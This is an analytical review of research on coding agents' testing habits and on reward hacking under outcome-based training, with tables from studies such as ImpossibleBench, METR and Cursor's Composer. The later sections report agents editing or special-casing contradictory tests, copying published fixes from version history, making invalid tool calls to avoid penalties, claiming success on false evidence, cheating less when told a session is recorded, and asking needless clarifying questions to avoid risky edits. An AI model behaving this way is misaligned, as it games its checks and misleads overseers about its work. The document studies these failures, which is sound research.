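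Of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or already present in 321. Agents can check this by running the same test on the code from before the stage began. If the test fails there too, the new code isn't the cause. They had done this in only 23 of the 321 cases. Some of the unchecked dismissals may have been correct, since nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. But a program that only counted test runs would record self-verification in all of these cases.

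Agents also overlooked their earlier mistakes in 95% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed a mistake in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detecting mistakes seems to have been harder than repairing them.

### Useful revision and repetitive loops

Backtracking is even harder to evaluate than testing, because comparing rollouts on the same task isn't enough. Suppose one agent attempts the same bug 100 times. Its first idea is right in 60 attempts, and 54 of those pass. Its first idea is wrong in the other 40. The agent drops the wrong idea in 20 of these attempts, and 10 pass. It persists with the idea in the remaining 20, and 2 pass.

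Suppose an agent attempts the same task many times, passing 50% of the attempts in which it backtracks and 70% (56 of 80) of those in which it doesn't. Backtracking looks harmful, even if it raises the pass rate from 10% to 50% when the first idea has failed. The comparison is misleading because only some attempts need backtracking. A fair comparison would start from the moment the first idea fails.

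What the agent does after turning back also matters. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) hand-labelled 120 rollouts from three older agents. For each pair of consecutive actions, they noted, among other things, whether the agent had repeated itself without any change or moved in a new direction. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each label, first in successful rollouts and then in failed ones.

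| Agent | New direction: successful, failed | Repetition: successful, failed |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 26.1, 16.7 | 5.3, 11.3 |
| OpenHands | 28.6, 23.3 | 0.5, 1.3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19.5, 21.2 | 0.0, 7.3 |

Repetition was more common in failed rollouts for all three agents, and changes of direction were more common in successful rollouts for two of them. Changes of direction include backtracking, but also ordinary moves from searching to editing. For example, OpenHands spent six steps reading about one class in Django and then switched to reproducing the issue.

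Abandoning an idea can also do harm. In one rollout, RepairAgent reached a plausible fix, tried to refine it, and submitted an empty patch by mistake. The correct patch was available at step 6, but the agent became confused and continued to step 38. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, the best agent failed one of the 12 small unsolved tasks because it abandoned a correct fix.

Bouzenia and Pradel didn't adjust for difficulty, and they had only about ten successful rollouts per agent. Failure may also cause repetition, since an agent with no solution often keeps going until it reaches a limit. In support of this reading, *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that most failed rollouts continued long after success had become impossible. In 26% of them, the agent claimed success on false evidence, typically from the point where it could no longer recover.

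A strict definition helps separate loops from ordinary debugging. Badertdinov and Golubev count a repeated failure only when an agent runs the same command on the same files twice in a row and it fails both times. If the agent edits the code between two failing runs of a test, the second run doesn't count, because the agent has tried something new. The measure therefore misses loops in which the agent alternates between two useless edits.

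### Why logs can't identify the training stage

A finished agent's behavior depends on several training stages, the prompt, the scaffold and the effort setting, so outsiders can't tell from its logs whether an outcome reward produced a given habit.

Comparing successive models doesn't show which habits came from outcome rewards, because developers change many things between releases. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.6 used a flag that shortens test output in 23% of its test runs, while Claude Opus 5 used it in almost all of its runs. Imitation, a penalty on length, or an outcome reward that favoured agents with more room left in their context could each have produced this change. GPT models took fewer actions per rollout over a similar series of releases, from 24.4 for GPT-5.4 to 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cause is equally unclear.

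Badertdinov and Golubev used eight measures of behaviour to match a configuration's rollouts on one set of projects to its rollouts on another, and picked the right one out of 111 candidates 85% of the time. Differences in the mix of tasks may have made this easier, but the result suggests that each agent has a fairly stable way of working. That stability doesn't show where a habit came from either, because a habit copied from demonstrations could be just as stable as one strengthened by reward.

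Logs can at least show what an outcome reward would reinforce if developers trained on these rollouts. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis by Sahoo and colleagues, who found that 10.7% of the passing rollouts they evaluated had a poor process, with blind retries, missing verification or disordered work. A 0/1 reward would give those rollouts the same score as careful ones.

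*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) compares failed and successful rollouts in a similar way but does not explain why any particular rollout failed. It proposes experiments that change an agent's prompt, tools or validation strategy while holding the rest of the comparison constant.

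## What happens when agents are told to write tests or not to

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents' habit of writing new test files. They counted how often six models wrote such files on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Then they changed the prompts of four of the models, but not their weights, to request more or fewer test files, and compared the number of bugs solved.

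All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Its default prompt recommends testing edge cases and otherwise leaves decisions about testing to the model.

### How often six models write tests

| Model | Bugs with a new test file | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
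| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

The three models that wrote tests most often solved the fewest bugs. Weaker models may need tests more, so this doesn't show that writing them does harm. Each model wrote test files about as often for the bugs it solved as for those it didn't. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 84.9% of solved bugs and 79.7% of unsolved ones. DeepSeek had the largest gap, at 92.3% and 82.5%.

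The 2.4% figure for GPT-5.2 understates how much it tests, because Chen and colleagues counted only Python files whose names start with "test" or end with "_test.py" or "tests.py". Their count leaves out scripts with other names (such as `reproduce.py`), checks typed directly on the command line, and runs of the project's existing tests. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, counted test runs instead of files. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.2 averaged 2.0 test runs per bug and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 10.5.

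### Looking at the program and judging it

A file with "test" in its name may not test anything. For the calendar bug, an agent could write either of these lines:

- `assert add_months(date(2024, 1, 31), 1) == date(2024, 2, 29)`
- `print(add_months(date(2024, 1, 31), 1))`

An assertion compares the result with an answer written in advance and raises an error if they differ. A print statement only shows the result, so the agent has to decide whether it is right.

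In the files written by the five models other than GPT-5.2, Chen and colleagues found 44,196 prints of runtime values and 8,796 assertions, or about five prints for every assertion. These counts exclude prints of fixed text, such as headings. For each model, between 70% and 78% of the prints showed a concrete value, such as a returned result or the contents of an object.

Much of what looks like testing in a log is therefore closer to reading, because the agent runs the program to find out what it does. This can help the agent diagnose a problem even if the file never checks the patch. The line between reading and testing isn't sharp, since an agent that prints a date and knows it should be 29 February is checking the result by eye. The counts come from the text of the files, so they don't show which prints led an agent to change its mind.

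A file that only prints a value will finish without an error even if the value is wrong, so a successful command doesn't show that the value was right. This may be one reason why runs of these files produced errors about as often on solved bugs (about 20%) as on unsolved ones (about 21%). Lin and colleagues, in their analysis of public logs, count a script that exits without an error as a success, so some of their successful "tests" may have checked nothing.

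### Changing the instruction

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file that could run. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts, and removed the advice about edge cases from their prompt. Each model then attempted all 500 bugs once.

| Model and instruction | Bugs with a new test file | Bugs solved | 95% interval for the change, in points | Input tokens | Output tokens |
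|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, no new tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, no new tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

The instructions strongly affected how often agents wrote tests but had little effect on how many bugs they solved. None of the four differences in bugs solved was statistically significant. Telling agents not to write tests did greatly reduce token use, however. Kimi went from about 1.05 million input tokens per solved bug under the original prompt to 0.56 million.

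GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 bugs that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Rerunning the original prompt would also have changed some results by chance. With only one run per condition, the experiment can't separate those chance changes from the effect of the tests.

DeepSeek's results suggest that chance accounts for much of the change in outcomes. The outcome changed for 21% of the 373 bugs where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, and also for 21% of the bugs where it wrote test files both times or neither time.

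The results on those 373 bugs may also overstate the harm of giving up tests because of how the bugs were selected. DeepSeek failed on 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had not. In the original run, it had solved 63% of the bugs for which it wrote a test file and only 40% of the rest. If runs that went badly tended to end before the agent wrote a test, then selecting the runs with tests also selects runs that went well, and a repeat would do worse on average under any prompt. The comparison across all 500 bugs avoids this problem.

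### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

For Kimi, the interval runs from 32 fewer bugs solved to six more. Chen and colleagues accept that the loss could be large enough to matter and don't claim that the agents work equally well without new tests. Both models told not to write new tests solved fewer bugs. Together they lost 113 and gained 91. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven. This is weak evidence that new tests help these two models slightly.

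Agents told not to write tests could still run the project's own tests and type short checks on the command line, so the results apply to writing new test files, not to testing in general. GPT-5.2 wrote its extra tests because it was told to. It may have gained nothing from them because it would already have written a test wherever it saw a need for one.

Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone, because the runs also differed in other ways. The original runs were public, and three of the four models used an earlier release of the scaffold in them. Some of the new runs accessed the model through a different service. The benchmark is also old, covers only Python projects and has known faults. If a bug's published fix was in a model's training data, the model has less need to test its patch.

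### Taking away code execution

Lin and colleagues went further and stopped agents from running the project's code at all. They used 200 bugs, the first 100 in SWE-bench Verified and the first 100 in SWE-bench Lite, an older subset of the same collection. They told the agents not to run tests or project scripts, and left out the software that the projects need to run. The agents could still search, read and edit files.

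| Agent | Lite: without execution, with execution | Verified: without execution, with execution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63%, 64% | 64%, 67% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 74%, 73% | 73%, 75% |
| OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7%, 6% | 13%, 14% |

The two commercial agents' solve rates were an average of 1.25 percentage points lower without execution, and Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens. Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction not to run tests, so Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Verified bugs with the test commands blocked in the tool itself. Claude Code solved 63 of 100 bugs with the commands blocked, compared with 67 when it could run anything.

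This experiment gives stronger evidence than the prompt experiment because it removed reproduction scripts and regression runs as well as new test files. Across both commercial agents, 21 of 400 pairs of attempts succeeded only with execution, and 16 succeeded only without it. If we treat the pairs as independent, a rough 95% interval for the effect of removing execution runs from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of two. Lin and colleagues also tested whether the results were equivalent to within five points, and only one of their six comparisons was precise enough to pass.

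One reason for the small effect is that the agents rarely needed to run code to find the fault. On bugs that the commercial agents solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either condition. Claude Code reproduced the problem before editing in 55% of these cases, but only about half of those runs produced output that pointed towards the fault.

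Tests that agents ran after an edit often passed even though the bug was not fixed. Claude Code ran its own tests on 80 of the bugs it failed to fix in both conditions, and at least one test run passed for 65 of these. For Codex, this happened on all 52 such bugs. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness when agents built new features.

The much weaker Qwen model did best when Lin and colleagues told it to run tests only once. It solved 14% of the Lite bugs and 17% of the Verified ones, more than with no execution or unlimited execution. With unlimited execution, it submitted a patch for only about half the bugs, compared with about three quarters under the one-run limit. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower submission rate to test output filling the model's context window. They did not enforce the limit, and the model often exceeded it, so the benefit may have come partly from the prompt's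 emphasis on editing.

An agent's testing can also change unintentionally. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents files of project guidance, such as style guides and notes on architecture. One way of selecting this material led agents to run the full test suite less often, with no detectable change in correctness. The experiment used three Python projects and could have missed a difference in correctness of 10 points or more.

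There is less evidence about limiting or extending deliberation. Lin and colleagues cite work by Peng and colleagues in which a limit on turns cut costs by 24% to 68% with little effect on the share of bugs solved. Lin and colleagues also suggest that agents gain more from deeper reasoning than from running code more often, but their experiment varied only agents' access to code execution. DeepSWE-Preview gained little when Together AI raised its token limit beyond 32,000.

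### Reproducing the bug first

The usual argument for reproducing a bug before fixing it is that the failure helps the programmer understand the cause. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), Cheng, Tufano and colleagues at Google tested whether the order matters for an agent. For each of 120 bugs that people had reported inside the company, they asked an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fix and a test that reproduces the bug. They told it to write the test first, write the fix first, or choose its own order, and ran it 20 times on each bug under each instruction.

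The agent's fix passed the human developer's test in 17% of runs when it was told to write a test first, and in 18% both when it was told to write the fix first and when it was free to choose. With 2,400 runs per instruction, a large benefit from writing the test first would probably have shown up, at least for this model. The agent mostly followed the instructions. Among runs in which it edited any file, it started with a test file in 79% when told to write the test first, 4% when told to write the fix first, and 25% when free to choose.

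The limit of 25 steps per run may have put agents that reproduced the bug first at a disadvantage, because writing and repairing a test uses steps. A test written first also helps only if it triggers the right fault. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that agents' attempts to reproduce a bug triggered it in only about 40% of cases.

The Google experiment also shows how the order of work can distort a comparison of logs. When the agent chose its own order, 24% of patches with a test had a correct fix, compared with 14% of patches without one. Under the test-first instruction, the figures were 16% with a test and 19% without. An agent that usually writes the fix before the test has probably done most of its work by the time the test exists. If it has to write the test first and then runs out of steps, it leaves a test with no fix. The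 presence of a test therefore partly indicates how far the agent got, whether or not the test helped.

Tests were more useful for choosing between finished patches. When the agent chose its own order, 18% of all patches had a correct fix, compared with 44% of patches whose own test failed on the original code and passed after the fix. Cheng and colleagues found a similar advantage when they compared patches for the same bug. A test can therefore help a developer choose one of 20 patches even if writing it didn't help the agent produce any of them.

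Cheng and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. In some, the agent fitted its fix to a faulty test it had written. In others, it abandoned a correct fix after an unrelated test error.

### Giving the agent a correct test

If agents gain little from their own tests because those tests are poor, correct tests should help much more. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a system that proposes a patch, debugs each failing test and tries again, for up to ten rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, the system solved 68.0% of the bugs using tests it wrote itself and 94.3% when given the benchmark's hidden tests. The researchers left out 45 bugs that their system couldn't run.

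The 94.3% is an upper bound, because the agent was working towards the same tests that graded it. Three programmers inspected 800 runs on two benchmarks and found only seven cases of crude cheating, which Han and colleagues counted as failures, so such cheating doesn't explain the figure. But a patch can pass a particular set of tests without being correct in general. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could see the correct reproduction tests. Some of their patches passed these tests but broke regression tests that the agents couldn't see.

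The system solved 93.3% of the bugs for which all of its own tests were valid, meaning that the tests failed on the original code and passed after the human fix. This is a fairer indication of how much good tests help. Han and colleagues conclude that writing correct tests is now the main obstacle. However, these bugs probably had clearer reports, which would also have made them easier to fix.

An agent also has to make good use of the tests it receives. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the hidden tests for SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent solved 49.0% of the bugs, while Han and colleagues' system solved 88.8%.

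Hidden tests aren't available for a new bug, so a more realistic experiment supplies tests written by another program. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes a system that only writes reproduction tests. With the Qwen3-Coder model, about 60% of its tests for SWE-bench Verified were valid. Adding the system's tests to SWE-agent's prompt increased the number of bugs it solved from 317 to 327 out of 500 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 143 to 153 out of 300 on SWE-bench Lite. Chance could produce gains of this size in single runs, although another repair system, Agentless, also improved on both benchmarks.

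The gain was larger when a simple repair program could revise its patch after a failed test. With the tests, it solved 226 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 194 without them. But it could make up to five attempts with the tests and only one without them, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts.

### What a finished agent can show about training

An agent may need a habit while it is learning but not later. For example, it might learn from failed checks during training to avoid certain mistakes, which would make checking less useful. An experiment that removes the habit at the end of training would then show little effect, even if the agent could not have become as capable without it.

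The result may also overstate how much the information from tests helps. Kimi K2 Thinking normally writes test files for almost every bug, so an instruction not to write them forces it to work in an unfamiliar way. That disruption, rather than the missing information, may explain some of the 13 bugs it lost. An agent trained without test files from the start might have learned other ways to check its work.

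A benefit too small for these experiments to detect could still explain why training strengthens a habit. If outcomes change on about 20% of bugs, as they did for Kimi, it takes about 2,000 pairs of attempts for an effect of two percentage points to be twice its standard error. Chen and colleagues had 500 pairs per model, while DeepSWE-Preview's training run included about 100,000 rollouts. Ye and colleagues found an advantage of 4.2 points for rollouts with self-written checks, which the results for Kimi and DeepSeek don't rule out.

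To find out whether an agent needs a habit in order to learn, researchers would have to intervene during training. They could train two copies of the same model on the same bugs, prevent one from creating test files, and then let both work freely on new bugs. It would take less compute to give the instruction used by Chen and colleagues to checkpoints from different stages of one run. If the instruction made early checkpoints fix many fewer bugs and late ones only a few fewer, the agent had probably come to depend less on its tests as it improved.

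## Habits that serve the grader instead of the task

An outcome reward reinforces whatever raises the score, so an agent can learn habits that exploit the grader's mistakes just as it learns useful ones. How much this matters depends on what mistakes graders make, how often they make them, and what agents do when the tests conflict with the task.

### How graders err, and what each error would teach

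Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how a grader can pass a wrong solution, often because the tests cover too little, or fail a right one. A grader may also reward features other than correctness, or leave some attempts out of the score. The table illustrates each error with the calendar bug.

| Error | Example | Habit it would strengthen |
|---|---|---|
| Passes wrong code | The hidden tests try only dates in January | Narrow fixes for the inputs a test is likely to use |
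| Fails right code | A test calls a helper function that the bug report never mentions | Recalling or looking up the published fix |
| Rewards speed | Each extra step lowers the reward | Submitting without checking |
| Rewards form | A style score favours short functions | Splitting code into needless pieces |
| Leaves out some failures | An attempt that ends in a malformed command gets no score | Malformed commands on hard tasks |

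Errors that affect all attempts equally do little harm. Suppose that a patch is right with probability q, and that the grader passes a wrong patch with probability f and fails a right one with probability n. The pass rate is then

q(1 − n) + (1 − q)f = f + q(1 − n − f)

If f is 10% and n is 20%, a habit that raises the share of correct patches by ten percentage points raises the pass rate by seven. Training still strengthens the habit, but more slowly.

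Grading errors can change which habit training favors when the error rates depend on the habit. Suppose the hidden tests for a bug require a function name that the bug report doesn't give. An agent that works out its own fix might be right 60% of the time but use that name in only a tenth of its correct patches, so it passes 6% of the time. An agent that looks up the published fix might pass 90% of the time. If the only passing attempt in a group copied the published fix, training strongly reinforces the search that found it.

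### How often the tests are wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined passing patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed along with the fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of these patches failed.

They then had a language model write tests to find differences between each agent's patch and the human one, and found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly wrong. From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the agents' scores by around six percentage points.

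One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. Under a certain setting, the program rejected ordinary points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary. The human developer corrected the test for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped that test whenever the setting was on, so the error message disappeared but the program also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. Training on this result would reinforce silencing an error without finding its cause.

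Tests also reject some correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, including tests that required particular implementation details (35.5%) and tests for features that were not in the description (18.8%). In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the problem description.

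OpenAI audited only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, and the rest may contain flaws too.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. These flaws are probably easier to miss, because no one has a reason to look for a fault when a patch passes.

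The best models scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed some of the broken ones. They may have submitted incomplete fixes, guessed an unstated requirement, or already had the answer.

These audits concern benchmarks, but developers often build training tasks from project histories in much the same way, so the graders for those tasks probably make similar errors. But the audits report average error rates, and by the algebra above, an average can't show which habits a grader would favour. Finding that out would require measuring whether wrong patches from careless attempts pass more often than wrong patches from careful ones.

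### What Composer learned from its users

Cursor has seen its Composer model exploit several flaws in the rewards used to train it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours.

Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as failures.

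Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without any planning by the model. Suppose a satisfied user yields a reward of +1 and a dissatisfied one −1. On requests where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, an honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.4. Training makes such attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all the options must add to 1, broken calls become more likely. This effect would largely disappear if training compared several attempts at the same request, because their advantages would average zero, but a live request probably gets only one answer.

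Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit seemed risky, because part of its reward depended on its edits and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never discouraged asking, so without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

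The problem was visible in the share of Composer's responses that contained an edit. Composer would have seemed to be getting more careful if the only measure had been how many clarifying questions it asked.

Cursor traced each of these habits to a rule in the reward and changed the rule, but it didn't publish a controlled comparison or explain how it found the broken calls.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because real users notice when the model hasn't done the job. That seems right for a broken tool call, which a user sees at once, but less so for a patch that looks correct and fails a month later, after Cursor has recorded the reward.

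### Finding the answer instead of the bug

Another weakness of benchmarks built from old bugs is that the fix already exists somewhere. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to audit 731 rollouts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro at its highest effort setting. In 63% of the successful rollouts, the auditor concluded that the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out, usually from the public web and less often from the project's version history.

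Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which suggests that the restrictions barely lower the score of an agent that doesn't rely on lookups.

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score, but the score fell by only 14 points when the model could no longer retrieve them. So it could solve roughly three quarters of those bugs without looking up the fixes. A lookup doesn't prove that an agent can't solve a bug, since it may look up the answer only because that is easier.

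A similar leak inflated a benchmark score at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that the SWE-bench Pro score of one reinforcement learning run rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. Scores on other benchmarks did not rise similarly, so the team suspected reward hacking and found that the agent was taking solutions from version history left in the task environments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from commit histories.

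Some agents search for a leaked answer even when none is available. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks from the Linux kernel and two other large projects. The environment had no network access and no later versions of the code. Nearly every model tried to recover the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answer.

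That explanation is plausible, and the sudden rise during Poolside's training run fits it, but Gui couldn't test it without access to the models' training. The counts may also include some honest work. Gui treats searches of installed packages as the most serious category, but one task was to fix a library-linking failure, and an engineer doing that might well check what was installed.

Researchers could test Gui's explanation by training some models on leaky tasks and others on cleaned ones, such as those of Ye and colleagues, and comparing how often each group searches for answers.

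### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to judge whether an agent passed a test honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to conflict with the written task, so that no honest solution can pass. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value to a wrong one. For the calendar bug, such a test might expect 1 March when the task calls for 29 February. The "conflicting" version adds a check that contradicts an existing one.

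The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to change them and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating the specification, which Zhong and colleagues call cheating. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, gave different answers to repeated calls, or changed how the program compared values.

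Two later experiments used the same idea on newer models. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude models on the contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as recognising palindromes, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification.

| Experiment | Tasks | Model | Share of impossible tasks passed |
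|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, one-off | GPT-5 | 76% |
| | SWE-bench, conflicting | GPT-5 | 54% |
| | SWE-bench, conflicting | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% |
| | LiveCodeBench, one-off | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, one-off | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% |
| | LiveCodeBench, one-off | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% |
| Ozer and Nti | Small functions | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| | Small functions | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
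| | Small functions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| | Small functions | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 0% |

The rates for SWE-bench are somewhat uncertain because some of the altered test files are broken. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. If no agent could pass the broken one-off tasks, GPT-5's rate on the rest would be about 90%, not 76%. But an agent that repaired a broken test file would also count as cheating, which would raise the measured rate.

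Sonnet 5.5 passed 43% of Ghosh's one-off tasks but none of Ozer and Nti's. Ghosh used hard contest problems and allowed agents to modify the tests, whereas Ozer and Nti used simple functions and told agents to leave the test file alone. Either difference could have affected the pass rates, so these figures don't describe a fixed tendency of the model.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop if it found a faulty test. In Ghosh's experiment, adding the sentence "This session is recorded" reduced Sonnet's passes on 60 tasks from 22 to 6. Telling Sonnet not to write special cases for tests reduced its passes to 1. Neither sentence reduced its success on ordinary tasks.

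Ozer and Nti added a sentence stating that the specification takes priority over any test that contradicts it, and none of the seven models they tested cheated in 280 attempts. Their original instructions had told agents to follow the specification but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Some of the models may have taken acceptance to be the real goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a similar effect. Agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases when the instructions didn't mention how code was accepted, and in 30 of 68 when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, even though they still forbade cheating.

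GPT-5 passed more than half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks even under a strict prompt, so unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. It may have had no obvious way to end the task, because the scaffold kept returning its failures and prompting it to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and request human help, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

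None of these experiments changed the models' training, so they can't show that outcome rewards taught the models to fit tests.

### Reasoning about the grader

Some models reason explicitly about how their work will be judged. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks required a new parameter in Django that the task description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of Django had such a parameter, and added, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

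Thinking about what a test will check leads to better code when the tests are good, and it isn't necessarily cheating. But in this case, the model had to recall the published release to meet a requirement it hadn't been given. The reward would strengthen both this recall and the attention to hidden tests, though neither would help with a new bug that no one has fixed.

When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited flaws in the test environment or used prohibited methods more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In some cases it extracted information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR found that this exploitation made one of its main measurements, the 50% time horizon, almost meaningless. The 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half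 the time.

| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting the attempts where the model cheated as failures may underestimate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task without cheating, as Jain's results suggest for Opus 4.8. Leaving those attempts out removes most of the evidence on several of the longest tasks.

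METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. Cursor's Cassano told Sequoia Capital that a model in training can sometimes tell simulated environments from real ones, and then tries tricks that have earned it more reward in simulated ones. The remark was informal and had no figures behind it. If it is right, habits that developers count during training may not appear in real use, and habits that appear in real use may not appear in training.

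In Ghosh's experiment, a model remarked that the task looked like a test in only one of 570 transcripts from the ordinary runs. This is weak evidence that the models hadn't noticed, because the transcripts left out their private reasoning and two of the three models wrote almost nothing outside that reasoning.

### The same skill, put to two uses

Suppose the calendar agent runs a test that expects 1 March, and the program returns 29 February. The agent reads the error, finds the line that produced the date, changes it and runs the test again. This is good debugging if the test is right, but it produces a wrong program if the specification calls for 29 February. The agent would look equally diligent in both cases if the log recorded only a test run, a relevant edit and a second test run.

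*ImpossibleBench* suggests that it is hard to separate honest use of tests from cheating by changing the agent's tools. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating from 33% to 38% on tasks whose tests conflict with the specification. A scaffold with more tools also increased both. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero but made the agents worse at honest work. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance, but agents could still fit their code to the tests.

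Trying to reproduce a bug can also lead an agent to look for an existing fix instead of investigating the code. Jain describes an agent that tried to reproduce an old bug in jq, a program for processing data, using a copy that was already installed. The copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent correctly inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and began searching for the fix. Anyone who measured care by counting reproduction attempts would conclude that this rollout started carefully.

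Task difficulty affects the two kinds of shortcut differently. Zhong and colleagues found that agents fit their code to the tests more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, while Gui found that agents searched for ready-made answers more often on hard ones. A likely reason is that an agent needs to understand the code to fit it to a test, but searches for an answer when it can't make progress.

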